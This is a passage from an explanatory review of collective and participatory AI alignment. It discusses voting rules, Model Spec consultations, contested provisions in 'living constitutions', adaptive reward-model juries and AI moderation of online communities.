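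The voting method also matters. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues asked people with disabilities and people from the Global South how an image generator should depict people when a prompt says only "CEO" or "nurse". Participants used ranked or quadratic voting, with equal or unequal numbers of voting tokens. In quadratic voting, one vote takes one token, two votes take four and three take nine, so people can support an option more strongly, but each extra vote takes more tokens than the last. If 60 people cast one vote each for A and 40 cast two each for B, B wins by 80 to 60, even though more people voted for A.

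Different voting arrangements produced different winning proposals, so an organiser can influence the result through the voting rule even after choosing the participants fairly. Participants rated quadratic voting with equal tokens the most democratic.

### Whether these consultations form a loop

A consultation is part of a feedback loop only if the revised rules change the model and people then judge its new behaviour. Collective Constitutional AI completed one pass through the loop. Anthropic trained a model on the public's rules and tested it, but the public didn't revise the rules in response.

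OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published six months before the larger project, reports that pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some changes to the Spec. In the *CoVal* test of January 2026, people mostly judged rewritten versions of earlier responses, so the test didn't show whether they liked models trained on the revised Spec.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a broader revision process, in which public criticism, internal testing, new products and changes in safety policy all lead to updates. Anybody at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments gives final approval. Training may lag behind the document, and models don't always learn the behaviour it describes. The process is a loop in that people can see what the models do and complain, but a complaint affects the models only after an internal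 decision and a round of training.

A consultation goes out of date unless it is repeated. OpenAI based its prompts on the February 2025 version of the Spec, and people's views of chatbots may change as they use them for new things. Repeating it with the same people creates another problem, because those whose views are rejected may stop taking part. Suppose half of the participants want a change and the company rejects it. If a third of the people who wanted the change then drop out and everyone else returns, measured support falls to 40% in the second round. If this happens again, it falls to 31%, although nobody has changed their mind. About two thirds of OpenAI's original participants took part in the *CoVal* test. Nothing suggests that the others left for this reason, but a company that relied on returning participants would need to check. Recruiting a new random sample each time avoids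 the problem.

### Recording disagreement in the rules

*Living constitutions* proposes a process for national AI models, with Denmark as the example, in which citizens suggest and challenge provisions and a committee with real authority decides. The paper acknowledges that without such a committee, public input gives citizens little power because nobody has to act on it.

The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition. A contested one has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who proposed each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a question open, for example when different countries' laws conflict.

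People proposing contested status for a provision would have to show that the disagreement persists after informed discussion, concerns values rather than facts, and comes from an identifiable group. The committee would review contested provisions regularly and could later make a minority version the main one. Outsiders could also use the record to detect entrenchment. If the same group's view is the minority version in every revision, they could ask whether the process is biased against that group.

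Developers would still have to decide how the model should handle a contested provision. It might describe the range of views, follow the main version by default, or refer the decision to a person. The record alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a minority's view affects what the model does.

*Living constitutions* tests the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers and half citizens chosen by lot. Some citizens are malicious and try to get harmful provisions adopted. A run passes if at least 90% of the adopted provisions are harmless. At least 95% of runs passed as long as no more than 55% of citizens were malicious. When the malicious citizens instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the limit rose to 80%, but fewer good provisions got through in time.

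Most of this robustness comes from the assumption that every developer is honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were malicious and used a mixture of both attacks, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% if developers held 75% of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 0% if they held a quarter. These figures would do little to reassure a public that distrusts the developers, and such distrust is one reason to hold a consultation.

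The simulation also gives every provision a true label, harmful or harmless, and honest members identify it correctly 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of a committee of 50 honest members is almost never wrong. But if 60% of them consistently misjudge the same kind of provision, the majority vote on it will always be wrong.

An unlucky draw of committee members can also do lasting damage, because the same committee serves for all 100 rounds. When 60% of citizens were malicious and tried to pass harmful provisions, 98% of provisions were harmless in the median run, but 27% of runs failed, probably because some committees happened to include too many malicious citizens. Drawing new members at intervals should limit the damage from any one draw.

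The committee couldn't keep up even when there were no malicious citizens. Citizens proposed 20 provisions per round, as many items as the committee could handle, so any claim of disagreement added to the backlog. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were waiting, and only 77% of the harmless proposals had entered the document.

### A jury that changes with the population

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes updating the judges instead of the written rules, to follow changes in a society's values without the expense of retraining the whole system.

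The method has three stages. First, developers use comparisons from many people to learn a few shared scoring functions, called reward bases. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these, so one person might weight a basis for equality heavily and another a basis for authority. Second, when a user asks a question, a language model writes several candidate responses. A jury of these personal reward models ranks the candidates, and a voting rule picks the winner. Third, as values change, developers ask new people a few questions and estimate their weights, keeping the bases fixed. Developers can then add the new people's reward models to the jury.

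Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral values, such as care, loyalty and purity, were set by hand. The personal reward models estimated these weights from the simulated people's comparisons and ordered 86% to 91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on three questions under four rules. Plurality picks the response with the most first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head majority contests. The fourth rule was the Borda count.

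The table gives the number of the response that won most often over 200 random juries.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality or instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda or Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (1 under Borda) | 4 | 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (4 under Borda or Copeland) | 3 | 3 |

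On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury chose the 16th century's favourite under two rules and the 20th century's under the other two, but never the 21st century's. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with each other most, which concentrated their first choices, while the 20th century's favourite was an acceptable second choice for many other jurors. In a real jury with old and new members, a united older group could win in the same way.

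Developers therefore have to decide how long jurors should serve. Freedman proposes keeping those recruited in the last ω rounds and proves that

distance between the jury's values and the population's ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2,

where δ is the most that the population's values can change in one round. The last term measures how out of date the jury is. If δ is 0.02, it is zero when only the newest recruits serve, 0.04 with five rounds of recruits and 0.10 with eleven. But a longer window gives a larger jury, which reduces the sampling error. That reduction can be slow. With six bases, halving the sampling error can take about 32 times as many jurors.

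The bound applies to the jury's values, not its decisions, so a small difference in values can still change the winner of a close vote. It also assumes that developers recruit at random and that the fixed bases capture what people care about. If a society began to care about something that none of the bases measure, such as the welfare of animals, new weights couldn't express it. The jury would also reflect any change in values that the AI had caused. The method therefore keeps the system close to what people currently want rather than protecting what they wanted before they used it.

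### When AI enforces a community's rules

Online communities already revise their own rules. Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit, for example, write guidelines, argue about difficult cases and change the wording when it causes trouble. A moderator who can't keep up with the comments might paste the rules into a chatbot's instructions and have it enforce them.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that having an AI apply the rules would weaken the process that keeps them up to date. Moderators learn what a rule means by applying it, and their disagreements over particular cases show where it needs to change. If an AI handles the cases, moderators lose that practice. They may also start rewording rules so that the AI interprets them correctly, which would make the community's norms depend partly on what the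 model can understand. The model's developer also has influence, because its instructions take priority over the moderators'.

This argument is about what could happen and includes no data from a community that tried it. It is most persuasive for ambiguous cases, since moderators probably learn little from deleting the same advertisement repeatedly. Neumann and colleagues accept that AI can assist human decisions, as long as members can contest the results.

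Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026), in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, are more hopeful about combining AI with self-government. They want communities to be partners in designing, testing and correcting AI systems. Developers would start from rules and other material that a community has already written, treat its discussions of real cases as feedback, and track how its shared understanding changes. People often discover what they want by judging outputs (known as criteria drift), so a survey taken before they have used a system can record preferences they soon abandon.

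In two such partnerships, Wikipedia editors helped build and audit models that assess the quality of edits, and a food donation service worked with researchers on a model that allocated donations better than the service had in the past. But Zent and colleagues count only groups with a shared identity and norms as communities, which excludes the users of ChatGPT as a whole. An approach that works for a few thousand committed editors may not work for a product whose users may have nothing in common except using it.

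A community's past moderation decisions seem to be most useful for training AI moderators where the community's standards are unusual. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on comments that Reddit moderators had removed or left up. They measured performance by F1 score, which balances wrongful removals against missed violations and has a maximum of 100. On a history forum known for strict rules, a small model trained on the forum's past decisions scored 76.9, while GPT-4o without such training scored 38.2. On a politics forum the gap was much smaller, at 78.1 to 72.2.

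Goyal and colleagues then combined models trained on seven communities and applied them to 30 others, where the best version scored 72. A new community could therefore get some help before its moderators have made many decisions. But the standards would come partly from other communities' moderators, and the comments dated from 2016 and 2017. The test used a fixed archive, so it can't show whether moderators' corrections would improve a system over time.

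A field study would have to do more than count corrections. Suppose an AI removes 1,000 comments in a week, 100 of them wrongly, and only 20 of the people affected appeal. If moderators restore those 20 comments, the error rate in the log is 2%, but the true rate is 10%. If developers retrain the AI on the log, the other 80 mistakes become examples of correct removals. The community could estimate the true rate by having moderators judge a random sample of comments without seeing the AI's decision.

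### What discussion adds to ratings

Asking people for reasons helps because ratings don't record why someone preferred an answer. That omission is how a bias could spread in the experiment by Hahm and colleagues. Written criteria such as those in *CoVal* show developers which features people wanted and let others object to them.

Reasons also help when people haven't considered a wider consequence. OpenAI's participants, for example, judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety. Discussion could have raised that issue, but they didn't talk to each other, and participants on Polis mostly read and voted, so neither consultation shows how informed discussion would have changed people's views. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, where participants did deliberate, people from different backgrounds came to share a number of values. That may reflect good arguments, but some participants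 may have gone along with the group.

The organiser's influence is harder to remove. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied six criteria for each. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these may have anchored people's responses. Ratings from ordinary use have less of this problem because users ask their own questions.

Consultations are also far too small to cover the rare situations that arise in hundreds of millions of conversations. A thousand people judging at most 20 prompts each produce no more than 20,000 rankings. Developers could use complaints and random checks of ordinary conversations to find where a rule causes problems, then ask a representative group to discuss how to change it. Because people often revise their criteria when they see real outputs, the group should also try a model trained on the new rule before developers adopt it.
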